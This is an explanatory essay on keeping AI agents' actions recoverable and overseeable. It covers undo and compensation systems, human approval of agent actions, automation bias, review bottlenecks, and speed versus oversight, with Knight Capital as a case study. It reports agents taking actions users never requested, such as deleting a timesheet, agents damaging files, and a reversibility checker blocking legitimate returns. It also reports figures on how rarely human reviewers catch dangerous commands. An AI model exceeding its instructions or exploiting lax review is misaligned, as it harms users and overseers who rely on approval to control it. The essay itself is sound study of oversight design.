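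Some tasks involve commitments to several companies, and no single snapshot covers them all. The standard method for such tasks comes from databases. Long transactions can hold on to data and delay shorter ones, so *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, with other work allowed in between. The system guarantees that either every step succeeds or it runs compensating transactions to amend the completed steps.

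Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to agents and write the sequence as

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, Cₙ, …, C₂, C₁

Each T is a step and each C is the step that compensates for it. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁ first and works back to C₁. The paper's example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. Suppose the agent has made three bookings and then finds that the hotel in Cologne is full. The prices here are invented.

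| Step | Price | Compensating step | What the traveller loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T₁: flight to Berlin** | $700 | C₁: cancel the flight | $150 fee |
| **T₂: hotel in Berlin** | $600 | C₂: cancel the room | nothing |
| **T₃: train to Cologne** | $60 | C₃: cancel the ticket | $20 fee |
| **T₄: hotel in Cologne** | failed | none needed | nothing |
| **T₅: flight home** | not reached | none needed | nothing |

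The agent cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. Every step in the saga works as designed, but it doesn't fully restore the traveller's starting state. She gets back 1,190 of her 1,360 dollars, and the saga cannot recover the other 170 because the airline and the railway set the fees.

The order of the steps affects what a failure leaves behind. If the agent had tried the Cologne hotel first, the failure would have cost nothing. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software developers, recommends leaving irreversible steps until all critical checks have succeeded. Similarly, in an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, the software reserves a flight and a car, takes the payment, and only then confirms both reservations.

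Cancelling everything may also be the wrong response. Microsoft's guide notes that a traveller whose hotel is full will usually prefer another hotel to losing her flights, and it leaves that choice to her. Paying 80 dollars more for another hotel in Cologne would cost her less than 170 dollars in cancellation fees, and she would still get her trip.

A cancellation can fail too. If the hotel's website is down, the software has to remember where it stopped and try again without paying any fee twice. If the cancellation keeps failing, the software has to alert a person. Provisional bookings also shift some of the cost to the seller, who can't sell a seat to anyone else while an agent holds it. According to Enterprise Integration Patterns, sellers respond by overbooking or by charging for cancellations. If agents cancelled many more bookings, cancellation fees would probably rise.

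### How much an undo function helps agents

Chang and Geng tested their system, SagaLLM, on four planning problems in March 2025. In one, friends are travelling to a wedding when an accident near the airport triples travel times. DeepSeek R1, working alone, wrote a new plan in which a driver set out for the airport at about one o'clock, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of what it has done can't undo it correctly, so SagaLLM keeps a permanent record of completed actions outside the model. Chang and Geng describe individual cases but give no recovery rate, and the agents had no real bookings to cancel because these were planning exercises.

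Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, provide better measurements. STRATUS is a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, such as a wrong setting that stops users from posting messages. Before each attempted repair, it records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures how severe the fault is:

μ = w₁ × (alerts) + w₂ × (broken service guarantees) + w₃ × (unhealthy machines)

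The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. If μ is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. STRATUS blocks any command that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues compared three versions on 13 simulated faults. All three versions used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The last column shows each version's total cost divided by the number of faults it repaired.

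| Version | Faults repaired | Average time | Average cost | Cost per repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One attempt** | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 | $1.06 |
| **Retry without undoing** | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 | $4.03 |
| **Undo, then retry** | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 | $1.27 |

Retrying helped little unless the agent first undid its failed attempt. Retrying with undoing took no more time or money overall than retrying without it, and most of the extra time and money compared with a single attempt went into the additional attempts. The difference between three repairs and nine is large enough to take seriously, though thirteen faults is a small sample, and a modern model would probably repair more of them on the first try, which would make undoing less valuable.

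The guarantee that STRATUS never leaves the system worse off applies only to what μ measures, so a repair that lost customers' orders without triggering an alert would not be undone. It also applies only between attempts. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15, and users face a worse outage until then. The guarantee holds only if one agent changes the system at a time and every undo restores the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult in practice, especially when outside systems are involved.

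### Looking for a way back before acting

Before an agent acts, POLAR, a system by Kang and colleagues that scores reversibility, looks for a way to undo the proposed actions. It works backwards from the last action in the sequence and blocks the call unless it finds a way to undo them all. The search adds no model calls, but an expert has to record the undo steps for every new set of tools, and POLAR never tests the recovery by running it.

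Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in three areas of customer service. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and area, though the gains may have come largely from blocking changes in general. The gains were largest on airline tasks, where scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models but fell for the two strongest. They also tested a simplified adaptation of SagaLLM's list of compensating steps, which raised airline scores for the same four models but lowered retail scores for five of the six.

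POLAR blocked returns and exchanges on the retail tasks because they have effects outside the shop's database. But customers use returns to undo purchases, so a rule that blocks every irreversible action can also prevent people from repairing an earlier mistake.

### Few research systems can undo anything

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 of them, about 6%, offer any form of rollback, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving stored information. Rollback here can mean correcting the agent's own records, compensating for a half-finished task, or undoing effects in the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues find that even fewer works offer a way to undo outside effects.

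Many of the surveyed works are about memory and had nothing external to undo, so 6% isn't an estimate for agents that companies use. Evidence from real deployments is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that covers rollback among other ways to make agents reliable, found evidence mainly from code repositories and test systems. Apart from studies of agents that run cloud systems, it found only one production study of agent applications.

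Ding and colleagues also explain that correcting a record doesn't repair the actions already based on it. If an agent has used a wrong price in 20 offers, fixing the stored price doesn't change those offers. To repair them, the company has to know which offers relied on that record, so the agent must record which information it used for each action. Few systems do this, and nobody can reliably reconstruct these links afterwards.

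### Where undoing stops

A customer who has read another customer's medical details still knows them after the agent deletes the message. Physical effects also remain. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Compensating Transactions*, gives firing a missile as an example of a transaction that can't be completely compensated. Other people may also have acted on a change before the agent reverses it. If the agent cancels an order for pans by mistake and restores it an hour later, the supplier may have sold them to someone else.

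Yang and colleagues built software that lets people supervise agents across several applications. It can't roll back other companies' applications, so before a rollback it warns the user about effects that it can't compensate for automatically. In a study, 37 people viewed the same recorded runs in the software's interface and in an ordinary chat interface. They felt more in control of recovery with the new interface and trusted it more. The warnings matter because users would be wrong to feel in control of recovery where an effect can't be undone.

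An undo function is also worthless if nobody uses it in time. Suppose the company holds every supplier payment for a while before releasing it. Each payment is worth 12,000 dollars, 1% of them go to the wrong account, and the company can't recover those once they are released. It discovers errors at random times, on average two days after the agent enters the payment, and each day of delay costs it 20 dollars in lost discounts.

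| Holding period | Errors found in time | Cost of delay | Average loss from errors | Total per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0% | $0 | $120 | $120 |
| **1 day** | 39% | $20 | $73 | $93 |
| **2 days** | 63% | $40 | $44 | $84 |
| **7 days** | 97% | $140 | $4 | $144 |

On these numbers, the company should hold payments for about two days and accept that more than a third of the errors will get through. Holding payments for a week would prevent nearly all of the losses but cost more than having no delay. If the accounts department found errors within hours, a short delay would prevent almost as much of the loss. Faster detection can therefore do as much to make actions recoverable as a better undo function can.

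### How far the line can move

Engineering can do the most to make actions recoverable inside a company's own systems, where copies, snapshots and backup folders make it possible to undo most changes to files, code and settings. These safeguards require storage, extra computing and some waiting. With payments and bookings, the company can limit the losses from many irreversible errors, but this adds fees and delays and requires suppliers and customers to cooperate.

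Protecting the company from bad contracts depends more on law than on software. No cap can reliably catch the email that binds the kitchenware company to a 5-million-dollar loss, because the promise is in ordinary prose. But the company can agree with its wholesalers in advance that only a signed order form binds it. A careless acceptance by email should then not be binding, though large orders will take a little longer.

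Engineering can reliably protect private information only before the agent discloses it. The company can keep medical details out of the agent's reach so that the agent can't send them to the wrong person. The agent will then give worse answers to customers whose returns depend on those details, and an employee will have to handle those returns.

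## Does a person's approval keep the agent's work recoverable?

The usual compromise is to let the agent prepare an irreversible step and have a person approve it. The kitchenware company's agent fills in a supplier payment, writes a contract or drafts a reply, and an employee releases, signs or sends it. A bad proposal does no harm if the employee rejects it, but she has to notice that it is bad. The catch rate in the break-even rule measures how often she does, and recent experiments suggest that this rate is often low.

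### Testers approved most dangerous commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one of the permission prompts that testers had to answer with a clearly dangerous command, though no dangerous command ever ran. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

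Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model, instead of a person, checks each action, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. About 17% of testers refused the command early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, but it is what one would expect if people stop reading the prompts after a while.

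The testers would also have added little protection beyond auto mode. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, which Willison points out is still 11% of the total, and the testers refused only six of those. Blocking every command that either the tester or the model objected to would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the model stopped alone.

There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic was justifying a change to its product, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks harmless ones, and a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The true gap between people and the automated check may be smaller, but it would have to shrink a great deal before the testers' approval looked like a good safeguard.

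In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only 1% were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Many users also turn prompts off, which is a clearer sign of fatigue. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the setting that skips permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

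### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Severe harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

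These were people's own projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. But flagged sessions aren't a random sample, and users who choose auto mode may give the agent different tasks. The comparison also depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report. If the safety system flagged 2% of manual sessions and 6% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer, severe unrequested harm would occur in about 0.13% of all manual sessions and 0.14% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would have no advantage. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

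### Doctors miss errors in drafts too

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. Psychologists first described it in aviation, and much of the recent evidence for it comes from medicine.

One medical study tested a situation much like the kitchenware company's email. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. One of the four mistook a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child for a stomach bug. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the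 errors on average, yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with real replies and analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. They concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). A busy doctor can therefore save time with these drafts only by checking them less carefully than she should.

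Expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not reliably. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received only correct ones. This happened even though consulting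 the AI was optional and, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% did so.

People seem to resist bad advice better if they have already formed their own opinion. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an estimate before they saw the AI's, and wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in only 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. (The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so this doesn't mean they resisted 93% of wrong advice.) In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions before showing them an AI system's answers. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% overall. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time. Physicians did so in 23 of 25 cases when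 no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. An employee may likewise be more likely to approve a bad contract if the proposal is well documented.

Careful review can work, however. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were so common that reviewers had good reason to expect them. Omissions are harder to find than wrong words, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

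### Rare errors are easier to miss

Two experiments on agents' requests, described below, found higher catch rates than Anthropic did. The table shows their rates alongside the others.

| Who reviewed what | Share of proposals that were bad | Share of bad proposals that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers, commands from a coding agent** | One per session | 14% |
| **Primary care doctors, drafted replies** | 22% | About 33% |
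| **Radiologists, suggested mammogram ratings** | 24% | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| **Members of the public, an assistant's actions** | 39% | 60% |
| **Volunteers, an agent's requests in a plain prompt** | 50% | 45% |

People tended to catch less when bad proposals were rarer. The tasks and reviewers differ too much for the table to prove a cause, but Biro and colleagues suggest complacency, which they note increases as a system becomes more reliable. Most of the drafts in their study were fine.

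If they are right, improving an agent makes its reviewer catch a smaller share of its bad proposals. Suppose the company's agent improves, so that 1% of its proposals are bad instead of 5%, while the employee's catch rate drops from 60% to 14%. The share of all proposals that are bad and still get through falls from 2% to 0.86%. The company is safer than before, but it has lost much of the benefit of the improvement. It now relies almost entirely on the agent to avoid making bad proposals, and may not realise this if it still counts the employee's approval as protection.

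In Utah's prescription pilot, the AI system has to agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases before it can advance. If the system were wrong in 10% of cases and the physicians noticed only a third of its errors, they would agree with it in 96.7% of cases, and it would pass.

### What the reviewer gets to see

A reviewer can't judge some proposals from the approval prompt alone. Suppose the company tells its agent to send the accountant only monthly totals, and the agent attaches a file that also lists every customer. A prompt that names the accountant and the file looks normal. To spot the problem, the reviewer would need to know what is in the file and remember the original instruction.

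Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much this information improves people's decisions. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen, and each volunteer judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the screen contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
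|---|---|---|---|
| **A short description of the action** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| **The exact details of the action** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| **Also the user's instructions and a full log** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| **The same facts, with the combined effect stated** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better information more than halved the unsafe approvals, but even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Decisions also took twice as long, and people rejected a few more harmless requests. The participants were few and unpaid, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

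Most products are closer to the first row. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the typical approval prompt is a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 real-world reports of agents damaging files and finds that failures of user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to their files.

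A clearer display can also make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues built a screen that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

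### Fewer decisions, chosen well

Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a line of code because it describes what the agent intends to do, and the user usually has an opinion about that. The 39% rejection rate shows that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe ones, since people can reject a safe plan because they want something else.

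A company could therefore focus its employees' attention on a few important decisions. At 16 seconds each, 100 permission prompts take about 27 minutes. In the same time, an employee could spend ten minutes on the agent's plan and more than five on each of three irreversible steps. This works only if the company knows which steps are irreversible and has made sure the agent can't take any other irreversible step without asking.

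Reducing the number of approval prompts isn't enough by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action stopped 60% of these. In a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the person. This group stopped only 54% of the unrequested actions.

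A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and when the assistant then asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered. Not all of the approved actions were harmful, and some people may have been glad of the offer to call the airport. But in every group, more than a third of those asked let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, though nobody had requested it.

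Even after a person approves a sensible plan, an agent can carry it out badly. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers tried three summaries, and people found the fewest errors with the one that focused on the process. A person who approves a plan to pay a supplier still has to check the account number before the agent sends the money. Users seem to prefer checking at selected points like this one. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants disliked having to check everything at the end, and one said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

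### A draft that nobody reads is an executed action

Drafts are a safeguard only if somebody reads them. If an employee approves the agent's replies without reading them, the agent is in effect acting directly, and the approval adds only a short delay and a few seconds of work. People can easily drift into this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that how closely people check an agent depends on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. They also cite evidence that programmers merge pull requests co-written with AI faster than those written only by humans, with fewer recorded comments and reviews.

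The law may still treat such a decision as a human one. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* recounts Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that, in public administration, the legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple, because an official can be formally responsible for a decision while relying too heavily on a machine.

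Even attentive review only makes disasters rarer; it doesn't make them recoverable. If the agent proposes the 5-million-dollar contract, a reviewer who catches 90% of such contracts still leaves an expected loss of 500,000 dollars. The reviewer could miss only one in 250,000 if the expected loss were to fall to 20 dollars, the cost of an ordinary bad reply. Nobody in these experiments came close to that. The rule that only signed order forms are binding protects the company better, as long as an employee has enough time to read the few that arrive.

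The automated check did much better than the testers on shell commands, where it can often detect destructive actions from the command and its context. But whether a contract would be ruinous may depend on facts that only an employee knows, so none of this justifies letting the agent sign the contracts. An automated check can probably replace habitual approval of routine, reversible commands with very little loss. A person's approval is still worth having for the few steps that could ruin the company, provided she has the time and information to refuse.

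A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally adding a deliberately wrong draft to the queue and making sure it can't be sent. If a reviewer stops all 30 test drafts, the company can be 95% confident that she catches at least 90% of similar errors. If she stops only four of the 30, the company should not count her approval as a safeguard.

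## How strongly does the need for speed remove people from the decision?

Even a reviewer who catches every error takes time, and that time becomes a larger share of the total as agents get faster. Suppose an employee spends eight hours on a job and a colleague spends two hours reviewing it. If an agent does the employee's part in six minutes, the whole job takes 2.1 hours instead of ten, which is about 4.8 times faster. Without the review, it would be 100 times faster.

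This follows from Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computers with several processors. If review takes a share r of the original time and the agent does everything else s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

In the example, r is 0.2 and s is 80. However fast the agent becomes, the factor cannot exceed 1/r, which is 5. Gwern uses this law to argue that a person who approves every decision will hold an AI system back.

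| | Work | Review | Speed-up | Reviewer's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People do everything** | 8 hours | 2 hours | 1 | 20% |
| **An agent does the work** | 0.1 hours | 2 hours | 4.8 | 95% |
| **The agent becomes ten times faster still** | 0.01 hours | 2 hours | 5.0 | 99.5% |
| **The first agent, with review in half the time** | 0.1 hours | 1 hour | 9.1 | 91% |
| **The first agent, with one job in ten reviewed** | 0.1 hours | 0.2 hours on average | 33 | 67% |
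| **The first agent, with no review** | 0.1 hours | none | 100 | 0% |

Dropping the review saves two hours per job however fast the agent is, but the faster the agent, the larger the relative gain. Two hours matter little to a company that needs one supply contract a month. The pressure to drop the review is much greater if hundreds of finished jobs are waiting for the same reviewer. But if the company can identify the tenth of its jobs that contain a dangerous step, it can review only those, in full, and still work 33 times faster on average.

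How much a delay matters also depends on what happens in the meantime. Finished code that sits in a queue only costs the company money. In stock trading, a delay can let competitors trade first, and in a cyberattack it lets the damage spread.

### Code waits longer for its reviewers

Agents now write code faster than people can read it. Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026) summarises Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study of more than 100,000 developers, in which coding agents produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more software releases.

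The best data on how long code waits for review come from the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. They tracked 720,542 engineers at 655 firms and compared firms before and after they adopted coding agents (reported in Woodruff, 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*). After adoption, the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer. Firms can't easily fix this by hiring, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews.

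These firms responded by reviewing more. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%, and they found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Woodruff had written that most teams were turning review into a rubber stamp, but he withdrew the claim after reading the study. He still suspects that firms paying for software to analyse their engineering are more disciplined than most.

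Other data suggest that some review is disappearing. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers, found that the median review time grew fivefold and that 31% more pull requests were merged without any review. If the total number of pull requests grew by about as much, though, the unreviewed share stayed about the same. In a curated sample in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being created. Hardly anyone can study a large change in six minutes, although the programmer may have read it before submitting it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that people review agents' pull requests less often than human ones, but that the gap is narrowing.

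Many companies also use AI to do the checking. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). This may not relieve the reviewers much. In a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up (Murphy-Hill, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*).

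The incentive to speed up review is large. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its present pace and 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does, so the second case ends with 2.8 times as much software as the first. The larger figure assumes faster review, but firms could achieve that with smaller changes and better tests instead of removing the reviewer. A change is also usually worth nearly as much tomorrow as it is today, so a backlog doesn't force firms to take people out of the decision.

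### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A trading firm that competes on speed cannot have employees approve each trade. If a share is briefly too cheap, another firm's program will buy it within a fraction of a second, before an employee could approve the purchase. Such firms therefore let software trade by itself, and in 2012 this cost one of them hundreds of millions of dollars. That software did not use AI, but an AI agent with the same access could do the same damage.

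*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what went wrong. Knight, a large stockbroker, was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so the old function no longer stopped after filling an order.

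The market opened on August 1, and 212 customer orders set off the old function. Over about 45 minutes, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The average trade involved about 100 shares and lost about 115 dollars, and no single trade was a disaster. In Christiano's bound, ρ is the most that one decision can lose, and k is the number of decisions made before anyone corrects the system. Here ρ was probably small, but k was 4 million. A fast system can therefore cause an unrecoverable loss through small errors alone if people take too long to stop it.

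Knight's software sent employees 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a large position building up, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. While attempting a repair, engineers made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old function there too.

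Gwern finds the loss unsurprising, since no high-speed trading firm can keep many people in the loop and stay profitable. But the safeguards that Knight lacked would hardly have slowed its trading. Knight installed the code over several days, and a second technician could have checked all eight servers before the market opened. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing blocked further orders once it was exceeded. If the positions grew evenly, they passed that limit within a second. At that rate, even an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the system after about 40 seconds and, if the loss grew in proportion, kept it to about $7 million.

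### What the rules on automatic limits require

American brokers already had to have such limits in 2012. The SEC had adopted its market access rule two years earlier, and Knight became the first firm it penalised for breaking the rule, paying $12 million, as the SEC (2013) announced. The rule requires a broker's controls to block several kinds of order before they reach the market:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a total limit set in advance
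- orders whose price or size suggests a mistake
- orders that appear to be duplicates

According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker may rely on manual controls only for orders that people handle entirely by hand. If any electronic system helps to execute the trade, the controls must be automatic. People still set the limits and review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them.

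Knight's case shows that a rule doesn't help a firm that fails to implement it, and some firms still implement it badly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, lists firms that set unreasonable limits and firms with no proper procedure for restoring a limit after raising it temporarily. If a limit blocks profitable trades, the need for speed can create pressure to raise it.

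### Hurried patches cause failures of their own

When a software company publishes a patch for a security flaw, attackers can study the patch to find out what the flaw was. Customers are then in a race to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. AI has made this race faster by finding many more flaws for companies to fix and by helping attackers work backwards from the patches.

Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). A security executive quoted in the article says companies install emergency patches in their core systems within hours, often without full testing.

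Untested patches can break the systems they protect. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a week of failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The aviation failure grounded flights across the country for more than four hours.

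The evidence that hurried patching caused these outages is weak. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on patches for flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, but the NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix that it had been rolling out since the summer, and said AI agents were not the cause. The government saw no sign that the outages were connected or that anyone had attacked the systems.

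Most patches can probably wait for a test. Of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. Suppose the kitchenware company needs a day to test a patch, and installing it untested has a 1% chance of taking the shop offline at a loss of 5,000 dollars. Skipping the test then costs 50 dollars on average. If a break-in would cost 200,000 dollars, the company should skip the test only when the chance of a break-in that day is above one in 4,000. Most flaws won't exceed that threshold, but one that criminals are already using against online shops may well do so.

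### Stopping is usually reversible

Some attacks leave no time for a person to decide. In January 2003, the Slammer worm spread across the internet and infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. At first, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, it would have grown more than 100-fold while a manager took one minute to approve a response.

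An agent that defends a network against such an attack has to act alone. But it only has to disconnect the infected computers from the network, and an employee can reconnect them later. Once a computer is disconnected, a person can decide on steps that nobody can undo, such as erasing its disk.

Isolating computers interrupts people's work, and the lost hours can't be recovered. In a hospital, those hours could matter a great deal. An agent that isolates every computer in response to a false alarm causes an outage itself. The company can limit this damage by letting the agent isolate up to 20 office computers before it has to ask, and by exempting essential machines from isolation.

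Knight also needed to stop its faulty system. Switching it off would have lost the firm some business that morning, but the firm could have switched it back on after the repair. In many emergencies, the urgent step is reversible, like this one, and people can take longer over the irreversible ones.

### Weapons

When a ship has seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, pausing doesn't help, because being hit is as irreversible as firing. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023 according to public records as of early 2026, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require someone to approve each shot. Certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are also exempt from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need.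 People use their judgment before such a system fires, when they decide where to switch it on and what it may shoot at.

In early 2026, the department disagreed with Anthropic over limits of this kind. It wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Anthropic said it objected to the weapons because current models were not reliable enough. The need for speed doesn't resolve that objection, because firing quickly at the wrong target is worse than not firing.

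### People can decide beforehand

When approval is too slow, people can often set limits in advance. Suppose the kitchenware company's agent buys advertising space in online auctions that last a tenth of a second. No employee could approve a bid in that time, but the company can cap each bid at two dollars and the total at 500 dollars a day, and check the results every morning. It can then lose at most 500 dollars on bids before someone checks, so the stakes are low even though the agent makes thousands of irreversible purchases.

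A circuit breaker does something similar for a whole market. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally halts all stock trading for 15 minutes, which gives people time to find out what is happening. A firm that paused alone would lose out to its competitors, but a rule that stops everyone at once removes that disadvantage.

Driving has no quantity that software could cap, as it could cap money spent or computers isolated. A taxi company can restrict its cars to mapped streets and good weather, which makes a fatal mistake less likely, but a car that stays within those limits can still kill someone. A missile defence system can likewise kill people while staying within its limits if it mistakes an airliner for an attacker. The case for letting such systems act has to rest on how often they make mistakes, as it does for Waymo's taxis.

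### How much work is too fast for people?

Speed makes direct execution necessary only if the action is consequential and irreversible, a short delay would destroy most of its value, and no reversible step could hold the situation until a person decides. Code review doesn't qualify, because the code can wait. Cutting a computer off from a network is urgent, but it doesn't qualify either, because it is reversible. Driving, missile defence, some high-speed trading and a few medical emergencies do qualify.

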